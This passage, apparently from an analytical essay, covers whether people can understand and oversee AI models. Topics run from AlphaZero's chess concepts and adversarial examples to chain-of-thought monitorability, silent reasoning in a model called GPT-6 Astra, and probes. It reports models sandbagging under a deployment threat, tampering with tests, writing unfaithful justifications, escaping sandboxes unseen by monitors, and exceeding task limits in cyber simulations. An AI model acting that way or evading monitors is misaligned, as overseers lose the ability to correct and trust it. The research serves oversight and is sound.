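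This produces many directions, most of them familiar or useful in only one position, so the researchers tested whether each concept could be taught. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's example positions. They trained it on some of those examples and tested it on the rest. Students trained on a concept's examples learned much faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. The paper attributes this to the requirement that the student not already know the concept, so the figure doesn't measure how many concepts are unteachable.

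The last filter was for novelty. The researchers fed AlphaZero's own games and grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, and extracted from each set the main directions in which the activations varied. A concept passed if, for every number of directions they tried, AlphaZero's directions reconstructed it more accurately than the same number from the human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would pass both filters.

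A concept is "novel" here if it fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, as AlphaZero's network represents both. A grandmaster might already know such a concept but seldom get the chance to play it, so the researchers tested the surviving concepts with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

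| Grandmaster | Before | After | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6 points |

(The fourth player's reported gain fits 7 of 16 better than the printed 7 of 15.)

All four players improved, and together they went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to solving a little under half. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. That standard error seems too small, because an ordinary calculation over the 13 concepts, using those counts and the total gain of 11 puzzles, gives at least 0.32. The gain is then less than three standard errors above zero, which is still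 respectable but far less certain.

The main text also reports no control group of players. The AI students had a control group trained on random positions, but no grandmaster studied unrelated AlphaZero games and then took the same test. The players may simply have learned to expect odd moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that players at this level look for odd moves anyway. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems about right.

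One puzzle illustrates what the players were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to a square where a Black pawn could chase it away, and retreated to the grandmaster's square only after the pawn advanced. This took an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakened the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later, White could safely give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade that normally loses and would have lost here if the pawn had not moved.

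Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but the combination surprised the grandmasters, who called moves of this kind "something new" and "not natural". Schut and colleagues admit that it is not obvious what the puzzles for this concept have in common. They tried mapping the concept onto known ones and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces, but these are at most a hint of what it means. The player who studied it still improved from 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4. People can apparently learn part of a machine's concept from examples even when nobody can say what the concept is.

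### Human concepts that fade

A second chess study examined a Transformer, which makes it closer to the language models that people now have to oversee. The model has 270 million weights and plays at grandmaster strength without searching ahead. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect from the model's activations whether a position involved one of six human concepts, such as control of the centre or a knight outpost (roughly, a knight on an advanced square where it is hard to dislodge).

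The model processes a position in 18 layers. In layers 2 to 5, the best probes were right about 80–85% of the time for well-defined concepts. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65%. The probes were trained on equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, so guessing would presumably score about 50%. So the probes could barely detect the human concepts near the point where the model selects its move.

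Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien representations", but it may be that by layer 15 the model has already used the information and no longer needs it. A loan officer who has decided to refuse an application may likewise be unable to recall the applicant's exact income, which wouldn't make the officer's thinking alien. Failing to find human concepts is also weaker evidence than finding something else in their place, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero. The result is still a practical warning against looking only at the early layers, where a researcher would see a model that thinks about chess much as people do but would learn little about how it picks a move.

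The researchers also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row. Memorised openings don't help there, but concepts such as the knight outpost still apply. Experts labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. The abstract gives the drop in accuracy as 10–20%, but the detailed results show smaller drops, from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, with an average of about 7.6. Recognition of knight outposts fell from 83.6% to 72.4% with the best method. Recognition of control of the centre hardly changed with another method, going from 70.6% to 69.2%.

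Lomasov and colleagues say this shows that the model relies on memorised patterns where a person would grasp a principle. Part of the drop may come from the probes, which were trained on ordinary chess and then tested on unfamiliar positions. Several probes trained only on Chess960 did even worse, but that was to be expected with so few labelled examples. The model's play is better evidence. Its rating is about 2750 in ordinary chess but drops closer to amateur level in Chess960. Whatever the model has in place of our concept of an outpost doesn't transfer well to Chess960. Strong Go programs also have a weakness that amateurs can exploit.

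The smaller model poses a different problem for an overseer than AlphaZero, which used concepts that worked but that people lacked. The smaller model has something that matches a human concept on familiar positions but differs from it on strange ones, so an overseer who tested it only on ordinary games would wrongly conclude that it had the concept.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Image classifiers provide older evidence of a similar mismatch. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a model get it wrong. For example, adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a dog can make a classifier call it a cat.

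*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) argues that classifiers fooled by invisible changes to a picture are responding to real patterns in the data, though many researchers had taken these errors for a malfunction. Ilyas and colleagues altered each picture in a training set until a classifier mistook it for something else, chosen at random, and then changed the label to match the mistake. To a person, the new set was full of mislabelled pictures, such as dogs labelled "cat". Yet a new classifier trained on it did far better than chance on ordinary, unaltered photographs. The invisible patterns must therefore have carried information that real pictures of cats and other labelled objects also contain.

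If that is right, a classifier can be accurate for reasons that its overseers cannot see even when they look at the picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had earlier proposed a competing explanation, that tiny changes add up. Suppose a classifier gives each of 10,000 pixels a weight of 0.1, and someone shifts every pixel by 0.01 in the harmful direction. The total score moves by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10, although no single change is visible. This explains why small alterations can have large effects, but not how a classifier could learn about real cats from pictures of dogs labelled as cats.

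In 2019, Preetum Nakkiran responded to Ilyas and colleagues with adversarial examples that fooled one classifier but taught nothing useful to another, so at least some adversarial examples are simply defects. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Ang Li and colleagues, 2023) found that the invisible patterns were much less useful to systems that had learned from pictures in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts. This matters for the natural abstraction dispute because a pattern that helps only one kind of learner looks more like a quirk of the training method than a part of the world's structure that people miss.

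People may also be slightly sensitive to the patterns. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed volunteers two altered versions of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. The volunteers' choices matched the classifier's somewhat more often than chance, even when the alterations were very small. This sensitivity is too weak for anyone to use it to check a classifier's work.

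Carlsmith draws some comfort from image models, which classify in partly non-human ways but can still be reliable enough for practical use. This is reasonable when inputs arise by accident, but less reassuring when someone is searching for inputs that make the model fail, because the search finds cases that would otherwise be rare.

### Do large models agree with people, or with one another?

Chess engines and image classifiers are narrow systems. Oktar and colleagues suggested that models that do well across many tasks come to represent things more as people do. One way to test this is to show a person or a model three objects and ask which is the odd one out. Enough of these choices reveal which distinctions the person or model relies on.

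Changde Du and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected millions of such choices from AI models about 1,854 everyday objects. They could account for the choices with 66 dimensions, most of which people could easily interpret. The objects clustered much as they do in human judgments. This is roughly what Carlsmith would predict, because the models had read an enormous amount of human writing about these objects.

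A similar study of image networks by Florian Mahner and colleagues (2025) found a weaker match with people. People sorted mostly by what things are, while the networks gave more weight to how things look. Many of the networks' dimensions seemed at first to have an obvious meaning, but a direct comparison with the human dimensions showed substantial differences. Someone who labelled a dimension after looking at a few typical pictures would have been satisfied with a label that did not fit the other pictures.

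Language models also differ from people in finer distinctions. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani and colleagues, 2025), cited by Lomasov and colleagues, found that people and language models compress information differently. The models' category boundaries roughly matched people's, but the models were worse at capturing which members people find typical, for example that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. None of these studies bears on Yudkowsky's harder cases, because robins and hammers are things in the environment, and he said agreement about those would not surprise him.

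Whether models agree with one another is a separate question. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that large models are converging on a shared representation of reality, and Wentworth and Lorell cite it in support of their own view. One of its measures compares the nearest neighbours that a vision model and a language model give for the same item, such as a captioned photograph. The score is the share of neighbours the two lists have in common. It rises as the models improve, which is striking given how different their inputs are, but it reached only about 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or real disagreement, and either reading is reasonable.

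In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha and colleagues (2025) reported a stronger result for text. They converted one model's numerical representations of texts into another's without any matching pairs to learn from, which could hardly work unless the two had a similar overall shape. Kumar and colleagues (2025) reported a contrasting result in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, where they compared small networks that drew the same image but had been produced in different ways. Some had a tidy internal structure in which one part controlled one feature of the image, while others were tangled. The networks were tiny, so the result may not apply to large models.

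Even if models converged completely on the same concepts, this would both help and hinder oversight. Models that share concepts with one another but not with people would be good at interpreting each other, but they might all overlook the same faults.

The evidence counts against the most sweeping version of Yudkowsky's claim, because human concepts appear both in systems that learned from human text and in AlphaZero, which never saw a human game. These systems may also have concepts that people lack, and AlphaZero seems to have had some. An overseer needs to know about those too, but Wentworth's hypothesis, as he states it in his post, concerns only whether human concepts have counterparts in the machine.

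### What people have managed to learn

So far, people have learned machine concepts under special conditions. The grandmasters are among the best few players alive. They had examples that researchers had extracted from AlphaZero's internals and sorted by concept, and the program's answers were good enough to treat as correct. The researchers had also filtered out concepts that weren't teachable. Schut and colleagues think that other learners might need a different teaching method.

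Researchers have been slower to describe these concepts than to detect them. The AlphaZero concepts have no names, and Schut and colleagues suggest that a truly new concept may need a new word. People are even further from grasping the patterns in adversarial examples. Researchers can produce these patterns at will and measure their effect, but nobody has put one into words or trained people to use it as a classifier does. The study of the smaller chess model found that human concepts fade in the deeper layers, but it did not identify what replaces them. These experiments have hardly examined the concepts that Yudkowsky worries about most, which concern a system's own values and workings.

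People can also learn a concept without being able to judge it. Suppose the bank's researchers extracted the spending rhythm and taught it to loan officers with a few dozen examples, as Schut and colleagues did with chess. The officers might become quite good at predicting whom the model would refuse, but they still wouldn't know whether the rhythm correlates with ethnicity. A grandmaster who doubts one of AlphaZero's ideas can play it out and see who wins. The officers would have to wait years to see who repays, and even then they wouldn't know whether the applicants the model refused would have repaid.

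## Can people follow a model's reasoning from what it writes?

Loan officers who can't judge the bank model's use of spending rhythm could read its chain of thought instead. If the model writes "irregular spending, likely to default, refuse", an officer at least knows which claim to check. How much this helps depends on how much of its reasoning the model writes down and whether the officer understands it.

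### Why the text counts as evidence

A Transformer handles text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token passes once through a fixed stack of layers, and later tokens can draw on what the layers computed for earlier ones. But a result from the top of the stack can return to the bottom only if the model writes it down as a token and then reads it. A model with 100 layers can therefore take roughly 100 steps that each depend on the one before, before it has to write something. So on hard problems the text serves as working memory, like the partial results people note down when they multiply two six-digit numbers.

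Korbak and colleagues consider thinking out loud less dependable on easier tasks, where a model may do it out of habit and could stop without failing the task. Even on hard tasks, a model doesn't have to use words in their ordinary senses, but they expect that it mostly will, because it learned language from human writing before it learned to reason at length.

How developers train these models also affects whether people can follow their reasoning. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever its program passes a set of tests. The model writes "the tests only use three inputs, so I can just store those answers", and then does so. The reward depends only on the program, so admitting the trick doesn't lower it. If the developer also penalised suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to store the answers without mentioning it.

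In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), says this was the main reason the company hid the chain of thought of its model o1-preview from users. A lesser reason was to stop others from training their own models on it. OpenAI has since tried to follow a rule against grading the chain of thought. Pachocki accepts that this approach reveals nothing about misaligned tendencies that don't depend on the chain of thought.

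Training can also affect a model's written reasoning indirectly. Korbak and colleagues point out that largely the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give nice-looking answers may make its reasoning look nicer too. Developers may cause a similar problem when they use a monitor to find and repair training tasks that allow cheating. Over many training runs, these repairs may leave only the cheating that the monitor can't detect.

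### Clear text, wrong story

People may misread a model's reasoning even when its chain of thought is in plain English. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a chain of thought influenced later ones. To find the right answer, they deleted one sentence, kept everything else, and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. The model always chose the most likely token, so the change could not come from chance.

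Two freely available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, wrote the texts while solving 15 school maths problems that any educated adult could solve. The 80 participants, all native English speakers with degrees, answered the same 50 questions. For each question, they saw the reasoning up to a target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked, exactly one of which had influenced the target. They also saw how the target would have begun without that influential sentence.

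Participants got 29% of the questions right on average, compared with 25% for random guessing, and the best participant got 48%. People who spent longer on a question did no better, and neither did people with a scientific background or more experience of AI. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time (the abstract gives 42%).

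One question helps explain this result. In the problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the question is which earlier sentence in the model's reasoning led it to write "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without that sentence the model instead starts writing about what it should find first. A reader might naturally choose the earlier sentence that mentions the 60 metres, but deleting it changes nothing because the number is also in the problem.

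The reader who chooses the 60 metres follows the logic correctly but misidentifies the cause. The method can also miss influences. When two sentences contain the same fact, deleting either one may have no effect, so the test counts neither as an influence. The problems were also so easy that the models hardly needed to write anything. Readers might do better on a hard problem, where each step uses the result of the last. Levy and colleagues expect the same pattern in other subjects but did not test any.

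Participants got 38% of the questions right on DeepSeek-R1's texts but only 21% on Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing. Qwen-3's texts therefore seem to have led readers towards the wrong sentence. But there were only about 25 questions for each model, so the choice of questions could explain part of the gap.

A loan officer looking for an open admission, such as "this postcode is mostly immigrants, refuse", can recognise it without working out which sentence led to which. But if the text mentions both a low income and the postcode, asking which of them decided the refusal is much closer to the question that participants got wrong.

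A model's written reasoning may also leave out the real cause of its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2025. Researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for wrong answers that followed the hints, and the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

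However, an explanation that doesn't mention a hint isn't always false. According to Exame, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint counted as faithful by other measures. Similarly, a loan officer who hears a rumour about an applicant may look harder at the bank statements and then cite only what they show. The officer's explanation is incomplete, but more informative than an invented one.

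### When the words drift

Levy and colleagues used texts that anyone could read. Korbak and colleagues worry that models' reasoning may not stay readable, because training that rewards only results does nothing to keep it in ordinary English. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Tomek Korbak said that models already use words in idiosyncratic ways and that it was unclear how much this hampers monitoring.

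The agent that wrote "We can notify? No user" during the Hugging Face attack had dropped most of its grammar, but its meaning is easy enough to recover. It would be worse if a model used an ordinary word in a private sense. If "tidy" had come to mean "delete the evidence", a reader might not notice that there was anything to decode, whereas complete gibberish would at least look suspicious.

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, suggest judging odd text by how it affects a monitor's predictions, which should get worse if the strange words hide something the monitor needs. The result depends on the monitor, since a faithful chain of thought in French is no use to one that can't interpret French. In their tests of OpenAI models that came before GPT-6 Astra, further reward training did not materially reduce what a monitor could detect.

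This is some evidence that drift had not yet done much damage. But the monitor in these tests was GPT-5 Thinking, another OpenAI model, which may have understood the other models' writing better than a person would, so the result is weaker evidence about human readers.

### Reasoning that nobody writes

A model can also solve a problem without writing any reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026), by Gould, Ward and colleagues, measures this ability with more than 30,000 questions in subjects from maths and coding to puzzles and strategy. The model has to answer immediately, and most of the answers are a single token, which leaves no room for written reasoning.

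The researchers estimate how long each question would take a person and fit a curve to the model's results. If *t* is the time a person needs, then

share answered correctly = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*).

The number *h* is the model's *time horizon*, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and *k* measures how quickly its success rate falls as the questions get longer. A model with a ten-minute horizon has an even chance of immediately giving the right answer to a question that would take a person ten minutes.

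Gould and colleagues estimated GPT-5.5's horizon at 3.0 minutes, with an interval from under a minute to 62 minutes. Their median forecast, based on the trend up to April 2026, was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and it was too good for the test. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), a follow-up using the public part of the question set, reports that Astra got at least 98% right on ten of the 37 benchmarks. A curve needs some failures to show where success falls off, and there were too few long questions for Astra to fail. The follow-up therefore added ten benchmarks that don't exist, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. The choice makes a large difference:

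| Benchmarks in the calculation | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 31 real short-answer benchmarks | 2.5 hours | 13 minutes to no useful upper limit |
| The same, plus ten hypothetical ones | 19 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour |
| The same, plus three hypothetical ones (4, 8 and 16 hours) | 43 minutes | 10 minutes to 5.1 hours |
| Only real ones that Astra did not saturate | 9 minutes | – |

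(The 43 minutes is a median over repeated fits, while the other figures are single fits.)

The follow-up's final estimate, "probably around 15-40 mins", is a judgment rather than the result of any one of these calculations. The made-up zeros are a fair guess, although a commenter correctly objected that the fitted curve doesn't predict them. Astra scored only 15% on KenKen, a number puzzle, and 31% on sudoku, so it would be odd if it could do a two-day task without writing out its reasoning. The number of zeros to add is much more arbitrary, as the table shows.

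The raw scores don't depend on that assumption. Without writing any reasoning, GPT-5.5 answered 39% of the competition maths questions correctly and Astra answered 77%. On the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.5 scored 1% and Astra 55%. On a task that involves following a chain of up to ten references, GPT-5.5 scored 63% and Astra 100%, although this kind of step-by-step work was expected to require written reasoning. The improvement was very uneven, with the Sudoku score rising only from 25% to 31%.

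A 50% horizon also makes the ability seem more reliable than it is. On the version of the curve with ten hypothetical benchmarks, Astra succeeds half the time on questions that take a person 19 minutes, but it reaches 80% only on questions that take a person about a minute and a half. A silent plan that a model could carry out reliably would be much closer to the shorter length.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also found a large jump. On December 2, 2026 it published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and a technical report. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings, Astra could solve, without writing out its working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for earlier models. AISI's earlier estimate for Astra, on maths alone, was 30 minutes. Strong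 students work quickly, so a problem that takes them 40 minutes is probably harder than one that takes an ordinary adult 40 minutes. The two groups' figures are therefore not quite comparable, but both suggest that Astra was several times ahead of the models before it. In the abstract of the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

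People disagree about what a model could do with this much silent reasoning. In the discussion of the follow-up, one commenter argued that even four minutes is more than enough for a person to ask "do I want to escape?" and think of harmless-looking ways to find a route. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes is too little for long-term planning or for evading good monitors, if the companies are moderately competent. Both could be right, because an agent can think silently again before each action, but a long plan in which every step depends on the last would still have to pass through the text at some point.

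The follow-up also found that putting the numbers from 1 to 500 after competition maths questions raised Astra's score by about 12 percentage points. The numbers contain no reasoning, but they give the model more tokens over which to compute. So a long text doesn't necessarily show the model's reasoning.

### Looping before each word

Some of the concern about Astra comes from its design. In a model with *recurrent depth*, a token goes through the same layers several times before the model writes the next one. The opinion article *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation* (Galetti, 2026) describes this as looping an interim output back through the Transformer. A 60-layer model that runs its whole stack four times can take 240 steps in a row between one written token and the next. This makes the computation deeper without adding weights.

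This weakens the argument from working memory, because results from the top of the stack can now return to the bottom without going through the text. But a fixed number of loops still limits how much the model can do before it writes, and a long enough chain of reasoning will exceed that limit. A design in which the model passes unwritten results directly from one token to the next, for any number of tokens, would be a bigger change. Korbak and colleagues warn that models that reason this way might not need to put any of their thoughts into words. The experts Taylor interviewed disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant.

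It is harder to establish what Astra does. Around its release, reports claimed that OpenAI had deliberately limited how much of the model's work people could see, to make it more capable. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) noted on September 5 that OpenAI had not confirmed this. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on LessWrong, treats Astra's use of recurrent depth as fact but says some people read too much into it. *An alien mind*, a commentary on Pachocki's essay, says leaked changes to the architecture briefly made the situation look even more alarming than it was.

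In November OpenAI published a study of why its models from GPT-5 to Astra had become less transparent. Инк, a Russian business publication, reports that the study attributes the change partly to architecture, but this doesn't confirm that Astra uses a loop. Astra's scores on unwritten reasoning don't confirm it either, since an ordinary Transformer with better training might also solve more problems without writing out its reasoning.

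Galetti writes that the new design requires Astra to report its reasoning only at intervals equivalent to about 30 minutes of human calculation. This seems to confuse a test score with a rule about when the model writes. Astra's horizon describes what it can do when it has to answer immediately, and it may write a lot when it is allowed to.

### What a monitor can predict

None of this shows how much misconduct a reader of the text would catch. OpenAI measures this with tests from Guan and colleagues, which it announced in December 2025. Guan and colleagues define monitorability as a monitor's ability to accurately predict some property of the model's behavior, such as whether it is about to cause harm. Checking the prediction requires knowing the right answer, and the tests use three methods to determine it.

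In an intervention test, the researchers change one thing and see whether the model's behaviour changes. For example, they ask it a cybersecurity question, then ask it again with a warning that the model will not be deployed if it turns out to have advanced cybersecurity knowledge. If the model does worse after the warning, the monitor should find the reason in the text. In one case the monitor could, because the model wrote "So choose C to be wrong. Do it." In another, the model gave a wrong answer without mentioning the warning. It may have hidden a decision to answer wrongly, or it may have made an honest mistake. A single example isn't enough to tell which, so the researchers compare many runs with and without the change.

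A process test uses problems that can be solved in only a few ways. If a maths problem requires a particular theorem and the model gets the right answer, the monitor should be able to see the model using that theorem. In an outcome-property test, the result reveals the behaviour. A model that makes every test pass on an impossible coding task must have tampered with something, so the researchers can check whether the monitor noticed.

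Guan and colleagues score the monitor by multiplying the share of real cases it flags by the share of clean cases it passes. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags cases by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The earlier reviewer, who caught 60% of wrong answers and passed 95% of sound ones, would score 0.57. The score doesn't depend on how rare wrong answers are, so it is useful for comparing models that misbehave at different rates. For the same reason, it doesn't measure how many flags are false in practice, and the reviewer would still score 0.57 even if 99% of the flags were wrong.

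Guan and colleagues found most leading models "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable". Monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers, and monitors that saw everything usually did best. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons for longer can often match a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power overall. Guan and colleagues call this extra computation a "monitorability tax".

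Guan and colleagues also asked the model follow-up questions about what it had done and gave the monitor the reasoning it wrote in reply. This improved detection substantially in many of the tests, though they call the finding preliminary. It may work because a model with little reason to write during a task has to write something to answer a question. But the new text is still the model's own account, and a deceptive model could use it to mislead the questioner.

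In April 2026 OpenAI released most of the test data and the code for the score (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). Outsiders can use these to repeat the tests on models whose reasoning they can read, but the release doesn't give them the reasoning of OpenAI's own models.

Reading more of a model's reasoning doesn't always help a reviewer catch violations. Exame reports a UK AI Security Institute simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. A plausible explanation in the text may have led it to classify an action as harmless, but OpenAI's system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, doesn't explain the result or give the number of records. OpenAI had temporarily asked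 the institute to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning, so the test didn't establish whether another company's model would have made the same mistake. The institute said the restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

If monitors lost the text, they would have to rely on actions, and that is also becoming harder. In another of the institute's simulations, models tried to break out of a sandbox, a closed environment that limits their access, while a monitor watched only their actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, but the model still refused to try in 64% of the runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs (0.45 × 0.36).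 The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

### The argument over Astra

OpenAI's system card for Astra also reports "a substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with previous models, according to The Stack. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths, even for a monitor with access to everything. Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was "deeply worried" by the trend because chain-of-thought monitoring is a core part of the company's safety strategy and currently has no good substitute.

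Pachocki gives three reasons for the decline:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and the use of tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the line between the text they grade and the text they leave alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- The early stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, now produces models that are much cleverer before they write any reasoning at all.

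Models told to hide their reasoning can partly do so, but Bensinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that Astra cannot yet do this consistently on more complicated problems.

According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, OpenAI found that Astra sometimes wrote substantially less reasoning after researchers told it that someone was monitoring the text. Some successful simulated attacks contained no chain of thought, even on the highest reasoning settings. Astra evidently did not need to write out its reasoning for those tasks, so the text it had written earlier was weaker evidence of how it reasoned than it had seemed.

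Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and worked on *Think Fast*, was blunter about the change. TNW quotes him as writing that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition maths "entirely in its head" and that this was "extremely concerning". Pachocki replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He presumably feared that other companies would give up readable reasoning for better performance if they believed OpenAI had done so.

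The two men agree more than this exchange suggests. Both signed the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and weigh them when deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI measured and published, then released Astra with the lower scores. That decision reflects a weakness in the paper's request as well as in OpenAI's conduct. The paper allowed for it by asking developers to weigh monitorability together with everything else, without setting a level below which they should hold a model back.

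Pachocki hopes the decline is reversible. He thinks OpenAI could learn how its different training goals affect one another, and could combine reading the text with reading the model's activations. The first of his three problems looks the easiest to fix, because it concerns what developers choose to grade. Models' growing ability to reason without writing will be harder to reverse, since it seems to come with the general ability developers are trying to increase.

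OpenAI's November study attributes the decline partly to architecture, which isn't among his three reasons. According to Инк, the study also cites the models' growing ability, training methods and the wish to save computing power. A company chooses its architecture and its spending, so OpenAI could accept the monitorability tax and have its models reason at greater length, but this would be slow and expensive for a company that handles millions of requests.

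The study also found, in OpenAI's favour, that in some tests models with more control over what they wrote were no better at evading a monitor. The researchers therefore treat such control as an indirect sign of risk, not as proof of deception. A model may be able to leave things out of its reasoning without tending to do so.

Monitorability showed little sign of recovering by the end of 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Two months is a short time to change how a company trains its models, so this doesn't refute Pachocki's hope. Mowshowitz is more pessimistic and sees no plan to fix the problem. According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, so the cause is probably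 not just one decision at OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for misconduct that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but it saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

### Fewer flags

OpenAI also found Astra better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Pachocki calls it "significantly better aligned". Financial Express reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced roughly half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

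A drop in flags is hard to interpret when the model has also become harder to monitor. If Sol and Astra each misbehave 100 times, and the monitor catches 80 of Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's, the flags halve even though both models misbehave equally often. Weaker detection probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because a monitor can recognise many serious violations from the actions alone. To separate a change in behaviour from a change in detection, OpenAI would need the monitor's catch rate for each model.

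A model may also behave better because it suspects it is being tested. According to Exame, OpenAI's researchers measured how often six models wrote that they might be under evaluation. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts in one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real coding sessions. These remarks in the chain of thought give people a reason to distrust the test that the model's actions would not reveal. But a model can suspect a test without writing that it does, and the more it can reason silently, the less people can conclude from the absence of such remarks.

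The UK AI Security Institute gave models simulated cybersecurity tasks and checked whether they attacked targets outside the task. Astra completed such an attack on a software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This happened much less often when the instructions said that anything not listed was off limits, so part of the problem may have been how Astra understood the task. Its written reasoning was still informative in these runs, since it often acknowledged the limits of the task before going beyond them.

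## Can researchers read from the internals what a model does not write?

Pachocki hopes to make up for the loss of readable reasoning partly by reading models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it runs. Any step a model computes has to pass through its activations, even if the model leaves that step out of its text. But it is hard to work out what the numbers represent.

### Looking for one thing

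A probe answers a single question that a researcher chose in advance. Suppose the bank wants to know whether its loan model works out applicants' ethnicity. A researcher runs the model on several thousand applications from people who have stated theirs, and records the activations at one layer as a list of numbers, *h*. A fitting procedure then looks for weights *w* and a constant *b* such that

probability that the applicant belongs to the group = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

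comes out high for members of the group and low for everyone else. The researcher then tries the formula on applications that played no part in the fitting.

If the probe works there too, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. A loan officer can notice an applicant's accent and still decide on income alone. If the probe fails, the activations may lack the information or hold it in a form that such a simple formula can't detect. A probe for ethnicity also won't reveal the spending rhythm to the bank, because nobody thought to look for it.

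### Splitting the activations into parts

A researcher who doesn't know what to look for could inspect the model's neurons, the small units that make up a layer, one at a time. But a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, probably because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites the activations as a sum,

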